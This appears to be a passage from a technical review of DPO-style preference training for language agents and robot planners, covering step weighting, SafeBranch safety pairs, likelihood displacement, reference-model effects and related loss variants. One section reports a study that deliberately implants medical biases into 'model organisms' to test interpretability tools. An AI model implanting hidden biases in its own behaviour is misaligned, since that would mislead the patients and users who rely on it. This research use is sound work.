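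$$\phi(t,T)=\frac{\gamma^{t-1}\,(1-\gamma^{T-t+1})}{1-\gamma^{T}}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, the first action of a ten-step run has a weight of 1, the sixth 0.37 and the last 0.06. The formula also limits the influence of long runs. The weights add up to 4.6 for ten steps and 7.2 for 20, and can never total more than 10, whereas in ordinary DPO they add up to 10 and 20.

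Failed runs are often long. Shi and colleagues found that agents trained with SFT tended to repeat actions or write meaningless words, and ordinary DPO adds a term for every repetition. When they grouped the training pairs by the length of the failed run, DPO's results worsened quickly as the runs grew longer, while DMPO's held up. A longer failed run may also have a gradient with a larger norm, and the preferred output can lose probability only if the rejected output's gradient has the larger norm. That would connect these results to displacement, but they measured rewards, not probabilities.

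With these noisy failures in the data, DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons, but only by 0.005 to 0.025 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. DPO did better in the other two, both on familiar ALFWorld tasks. *SDPO* argues that the DMPO derivation misapplies the Bradley–Terry model and does not explain the effect of its length normalisation. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) still applies DMPO to agents that work in a command-line terminal, pairing a higher-scoring trajectory with a lower-scoring one from the same environment.

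DMPO's emphasis on early steps is a disadvantage for safety training. In the fan task, turning off the tap is the fifth of six actions. DMPO gives that action a weight of 0.27 with $\gamma=0.9$ and only 0.05 with $\gamma=0.5$. Yet IS-Bench checks 244 of its 321 safety conditions only at the end of a run.

### Groups of actions and stages of movement

A compromise is to compare short sequences of actions. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does this with hierarchical preference learning (HPL). GPT-4o divides each expert trajectory into subtasks, such as finding an object or operating an appliance. For each subtask, the reference model starts from the same context and produces an alternative sequence of equal length. HPL then continues the task to its end five times from where each sequence stops, and uses the average outcome as that sequence's score. Training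 starts with pairs of short sequences that differ clearly in score, and later adds longer sequences and pairs with closer scores.

HPL also includes pairs of whole trajectories and pairs of continuations. A continuation pair starts from a shared point in the expert's run and covers everything that follows. The two continuations share the same context only at their first action, so much of the credit problem remains. The same problem occurs within a group of actions, though over fewer steps.

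Gao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B with three seeds on ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of database queries. The average score was 60.9 for SFT, 63.5 for ETO, 63.8 for IPR (an earlier method that uses continuation pairs) and 67.3 for HPL. Cutting trajectories into fixed groups of three actions still gave 66.3, so most of the gain did not depend on GPT-4o's subtasks. The comparison does not isolate the effect of grouping, because HPL trains on several kinds of pair at once and keeps an SFT term. But in a separate test, removing the group preference loss hurt performance more than removing either of the other two preference losses.

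*GRAPE* (2024) introduces trajectory-wise preference optimisation (TPO) for robot control, which compares a successful trajectory with a failed one. TPO averages $\rho$ over the steps of each trajectory, so a long trajectory counts no more than a short one. *STARE-VLA* (Xu, Zhai et al., 2025) applies the same loss to separate stages of a trajectory, such as reaching, grasping, transporting and placing. Geometric rules mark the boundaries between stages, so that reaching, for example, ends when the robot touches the object. The method compares two attempts at a stage only if the robot completed the stage before it.

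Each stage also has a cost $\ell$, such as the gripper's average distance from the object while reaching. With $q$ as the average of $\rho$ over a stage, the loss for one stage is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[q^+-q^-+\lambda(\ell^--\ell^+)\big]\Big)$$

Xu, Zhai and colleagues intend the cost to distinguish degrees of success. But the cost does not depend on the policy, so it only changes the weight of each pair. A larger cost advantage for the preferred attempt makes the bracket larger and the update smaller. The term therefore gives more weight to pairs with similar costs, which may not be what a trainer expects.

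The table gives average success rates in per cent on two simulated benchmarks.

| Model | Benchmark | SFT | Whole trajectories | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | SimplerEnv | 41.7 | 43.9 | 51.6 |
| OpenVLA | ManiSkill3 | 15.0 | 18.0 | 20.8 |
| π0.5 | SimplerEnv | 57.1 | 53.6 | 60.5 |
| π0.5 | ManiSkill3 | 25.6 | 22.6 | 27.7 |

Training on whole-trajectory pairs made π0.5 worse than SFT on both benchmarks, while training on stage pairs improved both models. The largest gain was for OpenVLA in stacking one block on another, where success was 22.7% with whole-trajectory pairs and 43.7% with stage pairs. Stage pairs are not branch pairs, because two attempts at a stage still start from different positions.

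### How SafeBranch builds a branch pair

An agent rarely meets exactly the same context twice, so branch pairs are scarce in ordinary recordings. Tree search can produce them, as Wang and colleagues' household planner showed. Lee and colleagues instead construct them from the agent's own dangerous runs, in a method called SafeBranch:

1. The untrained agent, Qwen3-VL-32B, attempts the household tasks. The researchers collected 608 runs at four sampling temperatures.
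2. The simulator checks predicates, which are logical conditions such as "the fan is not on". It checks some before each action and others at the end of the run. These checks found 853 violations, 268 before an action and 585 at the end.
3. The simulator returns to the state just before the responsible step. If the violation appeared only at the end, GPT-4o first examines the trajectory and identifies that step.
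4. GPT-4o writes a short hint, based on the scene, the history and the violated condition.
5. The agent proposes a new action with the hint in its context. GPT-4o does not write the action itself.
6. The pipeline deletes the hint, so that the original action and the new one have an identical context.
7. A judge model checks that the new action makes sense without the hint, can be carried out, keeps the task on course and removes the hazard.

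The fan task produced two pairs. The first ranks turning the fan off above wiping it. The agent then wiped the fan safely, but declared the task done with the tap still running. The final check detected this, and GPT-4o's analysis led to a second pair, which ranks turning the tap off above declaring the task done.

The 853 violations yielded 753 pairs. Merging duplicates left 743, the judge accepted 675, and 633 remained after the researchers reviewed them. Of these, 475 came from the 78 training tasks. The researchers excluded the other 158, which came from the 32 tasks reserved for evaluation.

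In 390 of the 743 candidates, an action was dangerous because of an earlier action or state. The agent's new branch avoided the hazard in 255 of those 390. The filters also removed 67 candidates in which the agent repeated the rejected action despite the hint.

Training begins with SFT on the safe actions. A frozen copy of the resulting model then serves as the reference for ordinary DPO with $\beta=0.1$. Lee and colleagues call the DPO stage BranchPO, although only its preference pairs are new.

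Deleting the hint from the training data roughly doubled the safe success rate, from 0.138 to 0.281, when the agent was tested without the hint. In the fan task, the agent trained with the hint left in cited the "Step Guidance" in its reasoning, although its prompt contained none.

### Results on household tasks

The table shows the results on the 32 evaluation tasks. In "matched" trajectory pairs, both runs completed the task. APO-zero is a related loss meant to raise the probability of the preferred output and lower that of the rejected one.

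| Training | Completed safely | Completed unsafely | Not completed | Safe success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20 | 11 | 0.031 |
| DPO, trajectory pairs | 0 | 21 | 11 | 0 |
| DPO, matched trajectory pairs | 0 | 19 | 13 | 0 |
| SFT on safe actions | 7 | 12 | 13 | 0.219 |
| DPO, branch pairs, no SFT | 8 | 13 | 11 | 0.250 |
| SFT, then DPO on branch pairs | 9 | 10 | 13 | 0.281 |
| APO-zero, branch pairs, no SFT | 7 | 14 | 11 | 0.219 |
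| SFT, then APO-zero on branch pairs | 4 | 14 | 14 | 0.125 |

Branch pairs clearly outperformed trajectory pairs, but the shared context may not be the only reason. The safe actions in the branch pairs came from GPT-4o's hints, while the trajectory pairs used the agent's own safe runs, which are scarce when the agent almost never completes a task safely.

The evidence that adding DPO improves on SFT alone is much weaker. The full method safely completed two more tasks than SFT, and each was run with one random seed. Lee and colleagues also chose each method's checkpoint by its safe success rate on these same 32 tasks, which favours methods whose results vary a lot during training. Every later checkpoint of the full method had a safe success rate of 0.161 or lower, below SFT's best of 0.219.

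Two larger test sets alter the benchmark's tasks. One adds an object to the scene, and the other replaces the target object with an unfamiliar one. The table gives percentages of tasks.

| Training | Extra object: completed | Extra object: safely | New target: completed | New target: safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9 | 5.1 | 80.3 | 4.8 |
| DPO, trajectory pairs | 61.3 | 11.8 | 74.8 | 7.5 |
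| SFT on safe actions | 71.4 | 34.7 | 75.5 | 43.4 |
| SFT, then DPO on branch pairs | 81.9 | 35.5 | 69.4 | 46.9 |
| APO-zero, branch pairs, no SFT | 79.6 | 30.6 | 87.0 | 39.1 |

These sets leave little doubt that the full method is safer than the untrained agent. Its lead over SFT is again small, at about one percentage point on the first set and three or four on the second. It also completes fewer tasks than the untrained agent. Its completion rate is 8 points lower on the first set and 11 points lower on the second, and on the original 32 tasks it completed 19 where the untrained agent completed 21.

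However, Lee and colleagues give the sizes of the two sets as 147 and 138 tasks, while the rates for the untrained agent and the full method correspond to whole numbers of tasks only if those sizes are swapped. The APO-zero rates fit the sizes as stated. Some runs may be missing, or two columns may be swapped. Small differences between rows therefore mean little. For example, if the full method's columns are swapped, APO-zero was safer on one of the two sets, with 39% against 36%.

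A safety check during deployment still worked better than any of this training. When GPT-4o reviewed every step, the untrained agent completed 13 of the 32 tasks safely, and it also had higher safe success rates on both altered sets. This check requires an extra model call at each step, whereas SafeBranch made all of its 1,875 GPT-4o calls before deployment.

### Branch pairs without rollback

A branch pair needs only a shared context, so it can be built from a recording as well as by restoring an earlier state, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible in a real kitchen. Lee and colleagues tested this on SafetyALFRED, a set of recorded household trajectories with hazards. At each hazardous step, they asked the agent for an action twice, once normally and once after naming the type of hazard. If the second answer matched the recorded safe action, it became the preferred output, again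 with the hint removed. They obtained 367 pairs from 736 hazardous steps, and accuracy at such steps rose from 27.4% to 43.8%.

The method produced no pairs for spoiled food or fall hazards, and accuracy on spoiled food stayed at 7.9%. The test checks single actions against a recording, so it does not show whether the agent can finish a task safely.

Sampling several outputs in one context is simpler still. In *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026) sample candidate instructions and movements for the same camera image and task. A separate model scores how well each instruction matches its movement, and the best and worst candidates form a pair. They train on these pairs with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. A trainer could build safety pairs this way, but only with a scorer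 that recognises danger and a policy that sometimes proposes the safe action. SafeBranch uses hints because an agent tends to repeat its mistake when it tries again without one. In the same amount of time, SafeBranch produced about five times as many usable pairs as ordinary sampling.

For physical robots, Lee and colleagues suggest that a person could stop a dangerous proposed action before the robot carries it out and pair that action with a safe correction. They have not tested this.

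### Training for too long

The full method performed best at step 30. The published batch settings suggest eight pairs per update, so this was after about 240 pairs, or half a pass through the data. Task success then declined unevenly, from 0.594 to 0.517 at step 110 and 0.310 at step 150. By then, the safe success rate had fallen to 0.034, about the same as for the untrained agent.

Task success deteriorated faster with SFT alone, falling from 0.594 at step 30 to 0.094 at step 60 before partly recovering to 0.281 at step 90. Task success can therefore collapse without DPO, and a collapse alone is not evidence of displacement.

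The run that applied DPO to branch pairs without SFT did not collapse. Its task success stayed at 0.594 or above up to step 210, and its safe success rate peaked at 0.250 at step 90. Both runs that collapsed included SFT, but with one seed per method, this does not prove that SFT caused the collapse. A trainer who copies the full method should save checkpoints often, starting well before the end of the first pass, and choose among them using tasks that are not in the final test.

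### Whether similar branches cause displacement

Branch pairs isolate the decision, but the two outputs in a pair may be very similar, and theory links similar hidden states to displacement. In the fan pair, both outputs follow the same prompt, mention the fan and the wet towel, and end with a command in the same format. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a fall in the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected outputs as a general tendency of DPO, so there is no reason to expect branch pairs to avoid it.

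The two outputs share a context but differ in more than the action. Each contains a sentence of reasoning before the command, and that sentence makes up most of the tokens. The margin therefore depends on changes in the reasoning as well as in the action. Depending on the model, this may make the hidden states more distinct or make training adjust more irrelevant wording.

Lee and colleagues report neither log-probabilities nor the similarity of their pairs, and there appear to be no such measurements for other embodied agents trained on branch pairs. The indirect evidence is mixed. The stable run without SFT suggests that branch pairs need not damage an agent's ability to complete tasks, but the evaluation always used the most probable token, which can hide a large loss of probability. If falling probabilities were the main obstacle, APO-zero might have been expected to improve safe success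 on the 32 tasks, but it did not.

An earlier experiment by Song and colleagues was far less encouraging. They tried a version of ETO with branch pairs, in which the agent followed the expert up to some step and then continued alone. They used the final rewards to decide whether the expert's action or the agent's was better. With the same settings as for trajectory pairs, the model's average reward in WebShop fell from 63.1 after SFT to 8.3, lower than the 17.9 it scored before any agent training. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth and raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 brought the reward back to 62.8.

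Song and colleagues suspect that inaccurate labels caused the collapse. A good action can be labelled as rejected because the agent made a mistake several steps later, and a single run is not enough to detect this. But wrong labels alone do not explain why gentler training almost removed the damage. The collapse is also consistent with catastrophic displacement, since such a low reward suggests that the agent lost basic abilities as well as judgement. SafeBranch, by contrast, checks its labels with predicates and a judge, and its best checkpoint came very early.

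A direct test would not need much compute. From one set of runs, a trainer could build branch pairs and trajectory pairs, train on each for the same number of updates, and record how the log-probability of the same safe actions changes in held-out contexts. Computing length-normalised CHES scores for the branch pairs before training would show whether the pairs whose two members are most similar are also those whose safe actions become less likely. Sampling actions in the same contexts would then show whether the lost probability goes to another safe action or to a new mistake.

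## Demonstration warm-up and the reference model

Likelihood displacement happens in standard DPO despite two parts of the training that appear to hold absolute probabilities in place. The first is SFT on demonstrations, which usually precedes DPO and makes good outputs probable before the model learns from any comparison. The second is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model after SFT, which should keep the policy close to its starting point.

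### What the warm-up does

DPO changes the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs, so the result depends on the starting ratio. Suppose a planner turns the running fan off 0.1% of the time and wipes it while it is running 60% of the time. If training multiplies the ratio of turning it off to wiping it by 90, as in the first fan example, wiping is still about seven times as probable. If SFT on safe demonstrations first raises turning the fan off to 30% and leaves wiping at 60%, the same change makes turning it off 45 times as probable as wiping it.

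The warm-up also teaches the output format. In *TCPO*, Jiao, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained a household planner on 45,000 examples generated by GPT-4 before collecting any preferences, so that its replies would contain reasoning and an action in the required structure.

A warm-up on demonstrations only sets the starting point for DPO. Once DPO begins, the loss no longer includes the demonstrations, and nothing restores the preferred output's probability if it falls. SFT on the preferred outputs can make a fall more likely by making their gradients smaller. *Agentic-DPO* omits the warm-up, as a later section explains.

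### What the reference model constrains

The KL penalty in the original RLHF objective covers every output the policy might produce. If the policy moves most of its probability to an action that the reference model almost never takes, the penalty is large, whether or not that action appears in the data. The DPO loss uses only the ratio of the reference probabilities of the two outputs in each pair. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook account of deep learning theory, explains that without this ratio, training could reward outputs that were already likely instead of outputs that alignment made more preferred. That is a good reason to include a reference model, but the ratio does not keep the policy near the reference model on other outputs.

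*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* makes the gap precise. Let $S_x$ be the set of outputs that the data contain for prompt $x$, and consider an objective that penalises changes to those outputs alone:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\sum_{y\in S_x}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right),\qquad f(t)=t\log t$$

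If the sum ran over all outputs, it would equal the usual KL divergence. The paper proves that both versions lead to the same DPO loss, so minimising that loss cannot distinguish between them.

Their solutions can be very different. In the fan example, let $\beta=0.5$ and suppose the reward function gives 1 to turning the fan off, 1 to holding it under the tap, and 0 to every other action, including wiping it. The reference model holds the fan under the tap once in a thousand times. No pair contains that action, so nothing in the data contradicts its reward.

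| | Turn off | Wipe | Hold under tap | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| Best policy, penalty on all outputs | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.003 | 0.034 |
| Best policy, penalty on the pair only | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0 |

Both policies have a margin of 2 and a loss of 0.313. The rare action stays rare with the full penalty, but receives 86% of the probability without it.

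In the last row, the probability of turning the fan off falls to 37% of its starting value. The paper proves that this fraction, $1/e$, is the upper limit for any output in the data if some output outside the data has at least as high a reward. With only two outputs per prompt, such an alternative almost always exists. The theorem describes the best policies for the restricted penalty, so it shows that the DPO loss permits such a drop, but not that ordinary training produces it.

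### What raising β changes

In the derivation of DPO, $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty, so a trainer who finds displacement may want to raise it. Other papers describe the opposite effect. *SP²DPO* (2026), which sets a separate $\beta$ for each pair, associates larger values with stronger updates and smaller ones with tighter anchoring to the reference model. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) also treats a larger $\beta$ as stronger pressure from the preferences.

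The gradient step for a pair explains the disagreement:

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\times\text{margin})\,(g^+-g^-)$$

At the start of training the margin is zero, so the step has weight $\beta/2$, and a larger $\beta$ gives a larger step. As the margin grows, the factor $\sigma(-\beta\times\text{margin})$ shrinks. It shrinks sooner when $\beta$ is large, so learning also slows earlier.

In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) found that at a fixed learning rate, the policy's distance from the reference model first rises with $\beta$ and then falls. At very small values of $\beta$, the policy hardly moves. Runs with nearly identical loss curves can also differ several-fold in KL divergence from the reference model. A trainer should therefore retune the learning rate when changing $\beta$, and compare runs by measured probabilities instead of loss. Kruzhilov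 proposes a rewritten loss with the same optimum and separate settings for the two effects of $\beta$.

None of this changes the direction of the step for a single pair, which is always $g^+-g^-$. The earlier model with a two-dimensional hidden state shows the consequence. Its preferred, rejected and third outputs start with probabilities of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40. The table gives their probabilities when the model predicts the preference with 90% confidence.

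| β | Margin needed | Preferred | Rejected | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.000001 | Almost 1 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 0.01 | Below 0.001 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

Raising $\beta$ stops the policy earlier on the same path. The preferred output loses less probability, but it still loses some in every row, and the rejected output keeps more. In a safety pair, the rejected output is the dangerous action, so a higher $\beta$ leaves that action more likely.

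There is little evidence that raising $\beta$ is a remedy. Song and colleagues fixed the collapse of their web-shopping agent with a larger $\beta$, but they also cut the learning rate, so either change could explain the recovery. Raising $\beta$ partway through a run may also not undo earlier damage. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, two training paths that ended at the same $\beta$ produced models with different scores on the same capability tests.

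### Changing the divergence

Another approach replaces the KL divergence with a penalty that does not favour a fall in probability. An f-divergence assigns each output a value $f(t)$, where $t$ is the output's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and averages these values using the reference probabilities as weights. Changing $f$ changes the DPO loss only by replacing $\log t$ with $f'(t)$, the slope of $f$.

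The work on displacement-resistant divergences gives two conditions on $f$. First, its slope must go to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero, for functions whose slope has a limit there. This ensures that the best policy gives every output some probability, which the derivation of the loss requires. Second, $f$ must have its minimum at $t=1$ or above. For KL, $t\log t$ is lowest at $t=1/e$, so the penalty on an individual output is smallest when the output has lost 63% of its probability. Probabilities sum to one, so outputs cannot all fall at once when the penalty covers all of them, but when it covers only a pair, both can fall while some other output gains the probability they lose.

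SquaredPO uses $f(t)=\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which has its minimum at $t=1$. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{t^+}\log t^+-\frac{\beta}{t^-}\log t^-\right),\qquad t^\pm=\frac{\pi_\theta(y^\pm\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^\pm\mid x)}$$

This is the DPO loss with an effective $\beta$ of $\beta/t$ for each output. If a preferred output falls to a tenth of its reference probability, its effective $\beta$ grows tenfold, which strengthens the pull back towards the reference model.

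The paper tested this by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts for four epochs (passes through the data). Under DPO, 99.63% of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Preferred summaries still lost probability overall under SquaredPO, but much less, and the most extreme falls disappeared.

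The near-universal decline under DPO depends on the set-up. When Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct was trained on UltraFeedback, 35.57% of the preferred replies whose probability fell in the first epoch kept falling under DPO, compared with 1.64% under SquaredPO. Still, the Llama result is a reason not to count on a recovery. In Razin and colleagues' single-prompt runs, the preferred token often regained its probability within 100 steps, but almost none of the Llama summaries recovered for even one epoch.

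The next table gives the percentage of test summaries that GPT-4 preferred to those of the starting model. χPO is an earlier method whose $f$ has its minimum at 0.57, between those of DPO and SquaredPO.

| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 48.9 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 48.3 | 51.0 |

SquaredPO avoided the decline but barely improved on the starting model. After one epoch, when most people would stop training, DPO was slightly ahead of SquaredPO, though the difference was not statistically significant. The two scored almost the same on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, which both test chat quality.

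Part of SquaredPO's stability may come from a much stronger effective penalty. The experiments used $\beta=0.01$ for every method. If the preferred output keeps its probability, SquaredPO reaches 99% confidence once the rejected output has fallen to a hundredth of its reference probability. DPO at the same $\beta$ needs a log-probability margin of 460, so the rejected output's probability would have to fall by a factor of about $e^{460}$. DPO with $\beta=1$ would be a fairer comparison because it reaches 99% confidence at the same point as SquaredPO, but the paper does not include it.

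The condition on $f$ is also necessary but not proven sufficient, and the SquaredPO formula gives reason for caution. Suppose the preferred output keeps its reference probability while the rejected one falls to half of its own. The expression inside $\sigma$ is then $1.39\beta$. If both probabilities then halve, it rises to $4.16\beta$, so a fall in both probabilities can still reduce the SquaredPO loss. SquaredPO's advantage is that its updates fade before the probabilities fall very far.

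### When the reference model prefers the rejected output

The reference model can also weaken the lesson of a pair. Define the lead as the preferred output's log-probability minus the rejected one's:

$$\Delta_\theta=\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)$$

DPO's margin is $\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, where $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same quantity as $\Delta_\theta$ but computed for the reference model. There is no reference model when the trained model is in use, so only $\Delta_\theta$ determines which of the two outputs is more likely.

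Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call a pair pessimistic if $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is negative, meaning that the reference model favours the rejected output. For such pairs, the margin can be large and the update weak while the policy still ranks the outputs wrongly, which they call premature satisfaction. For example, with $\beta=1$, $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}=-3$ and $\Delta_\theta=-1$, the rejected output is still 2.7 times as probable as the preferred one, but the weight on the update has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12.

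The size of the problem depends on $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, the same leads give a weight of 0.45, so the update has hardly weakened. Premature satisfaction at this $\beta$ requires log-probability differences about ten times as large, which are more plausible for long replies than for short commands. Raising $\beta$ to limit displacement makes premature satisfaction more likely.

A better reference model helps only partly. Even with a reference that had already been through preference training, about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs were pessimistic. The proposed remedy, HyPO, treats a pessimistic reference as neutral:

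$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta_\theta-\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

In the example above, the weight becomes 0.73. With otherwise identical settings, a Llama-3-8B model trained with HyPO ranked 60.4% of test pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for DPO. A judge preferred the HyPO model's answers to the DPO model's 55.9% of the time.

The published benchmark results use a fuller version of HyPO, which has a stronger reference model and requires an extra margin of 10. It beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points across four AlpacaEval 2 scores for Llama-3-8B. Without those additions the gain was 4.7 points, so about half of the improvement came from the change to the loss.

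HyPO corrects the ranking of two outputs but does not prevent their absolute probabilities from falling. It pushes harder along $g^+-g^-$, so it could worsen displacement where that direction lowers the preferred output's probability. Yuan, Yu and colleagues measured the preferred output's lead over the rejected one, which cannot show whether displacement worsened. They also warn that HyPO can amplify a wrong label when the reference model ranked the two outputs correctly.

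Pessimistic pairs should be common in safety data for agents, because the rejected action is often one that the untrained agent chose. SafeBranch's SFT stage should make the reference less pessimistic before DPO starts. A trainer can check this quickly by computing $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for every pair with both the original and warmed-up models.

The reference model can also change during training. *ADPO* (Wang, 2025) compared fixed and changing references on simulated control tasks. Changing references suited exploration in noisy environments, while both kinds worked for copying a teacher policy from recorded data. The paper's comparisons with DPO provide little evidence about the standard method, because they treat its reference model as uniform.

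### When the policy cannot express the true reward

The DPO derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over outputs. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and replies, so changing one probability changes others. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this can make DPO fail even with unlimited, correctly generated preferences and perfect optimisation.

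Each setting of the network's parameters corresponds to one implicit reward function. Together these form a set $\mathcal{R}$, which may not contain the true reward $r^*$. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO finds the member of $\mathcal{R}$ whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones:

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\sum_{x,y,y'}n_{x,y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(p_{r^*}(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\Big\|\,p_r(y\succ y'\mid x)\Big)$$

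Here $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of comparisons between $y$ and $y'$ in the data. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward, DPO finds it. Otherwise, the result depends on how often each pair is compared.

The paper's example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It can therefore raise A's probability only by lowering B's. The table gives the results for $\beta=1$.

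| Comparisons in the data | A | B (best) | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Only A against C | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| All three pairs equally often | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| Only A against B | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 2.42 |

A has a higher reward than C, so it beats C in 73% of comparisons. To fit that result, DPO raises $\theta$, which reduces the probability of B, the best response. The policy now prefers A to B, contrary to the true preference, and its average reward is lower than before training. The same happens if the data include a few comparisons with B but far more between A and C.

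Here A gains probability and C loses it, consistent with the preference data, but training harms a better response that appears in rarer pairs. In displacement, by contrast, both outputs in a pair lose probability to a third. Raising $\beta$ reduces the harm but does not reverse it. At $\beta=10$, training only on A against C leaves B with a probability of 0.30 and the average reward at 1.97. Two-stage RLHF avoids the problem if its reward model is accurate, because it maximises the average reward over the policies the network can represent.

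The correction that Gopalan and colleagues propose, AuxDPO, adds a trainable number $\delta$ to the implicit reward of every output in the data:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y^+)-\hat r(y^-)+\delta^+-\delta^-\big)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\text{average of }\delta\,\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big\rVert^2$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. The extra numbers absorb the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express. The penalty restricts them to changes in reward that would not alter the RLHF solution, at least close to the reference model. In the example, the true rewards (2, 3, 1) split into (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can express when $\theta$ is negative, and (2.5, 2.5, 1), which gives A and B equal value and so offers no reason to move $\theta$. With the second part out of the way, the policy raises B.

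Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. When they trained on preference pairs made from other MMLU-Pro questions, accuracy was 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

These gains are large, but they do not show how often misspecification causes failures in practice. The example has one parameter, while a language model has billions and can separate most responses much better. AuxDPO also adds two free numbers for each pair, which could fit the labels by themselves if the penalty were too weak. For agents, an easy precaution is to balance comparisons across tasks and hazards. In Fan and colleagues' robot data, for example, one task supplied over a third of the pairs.

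### Adding a KL penalty to SFT

If DPO's link to the reference model protects a policy's existing abilities, an explicit KL penalty should give SFT similar protection. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) tested this in *How to Train Your Model Organism* while building "model organisms", models in which researchers deliberately implant faults to evaluate interpretability tools. Their models were versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with biases in medical reasoning, such as a tendency to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients.

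Models trained with DPO kept more of their medical accuracy than those trained with SFT. To test whether an implicit KL anchor explained this, Wang, Bau and Wallace added to SFT a penalty of 0.1 times the KL divergence from the original model, measured at every token of the training response. The table gives accuracy on general medical questions as a fraction of the original model's, averaged over the runs that successfully implanted the bias.

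| Bias | SFT | SFT with KL penalty | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's age | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Patient's race | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Patient's gender | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

The penalty made almost no difference to accuracy, but it helped SFT implant the age and race biases, with three successful runs for each bias instead of one. Wang, Bau and Wallace conclude that DPO's advantage is not simply a KL effect.

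The result is suggestive, but the test was narrow. Each average covers one to six runs, and the test used only one penalty strength. The training responses contained only the chosen answer, so the penalty applied to very few tokens and did not cover the reasoning that the models wrote when tested. It was therefore much weaker than the KL term in the RLHF objective. DPO also used learning rates about a tenth of those for SFT, which could itself have preserved more of the original model.

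These runs were also not pure DPO, because they included an SFT term on the preferred answer. When Wang, Bau and Wallace removed that term but kept the reference model, 70.3% of responses in the worst group of runs contained no readable answer. The reference model was therefore not enough on its own to protect medical accuracy in the main experiment.

### Tying an agent's actions to its reasoning

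When an agent writes its reasoning before acting, a trainer can choose which part of the output to keep close to the reference model. Jiao and colleagues propose thought-centric preference optimisation (TCPO), which learns preferences over the reasoning and applies this constraint to the step from reasoning to action. They argue that a planner's decisions come from its reasoning, and that training focused on actions can break the link between reasoning and action. In their example, a planner trained by reinforcement learning still produced plausible reasoning but followed it with an invalid action.

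After the SFT warm-up, the planner attempts tasks in ALFWorld, and the method scores each attempt. It awards 50 points for success, deducts one for each invalid action, and uses a discount factor to distribute the result among the steps. Steps with higher scores become preferred outputs. The published algorithm pairs steps from different stored attempts, so the two steps can have different contexts, unlike those in a branch pair.

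Let $h$ be the context, $T$ the reasoning and $a$ the action. The probability of a whole reply is $\pi(T\mid h)$ times $\pi(a\mid T)$. TCPO uses the action's probability as a weight on the reasoning:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,q^+-q^-\,]\big)+\kappa\,\big\lVert\pi_\theta(a^+\mid T^+)-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^+\mid T^+)\big\rVert_2,\qquad q=\pi_\theta(a\mid T)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(T\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a,T\mid h)}$$

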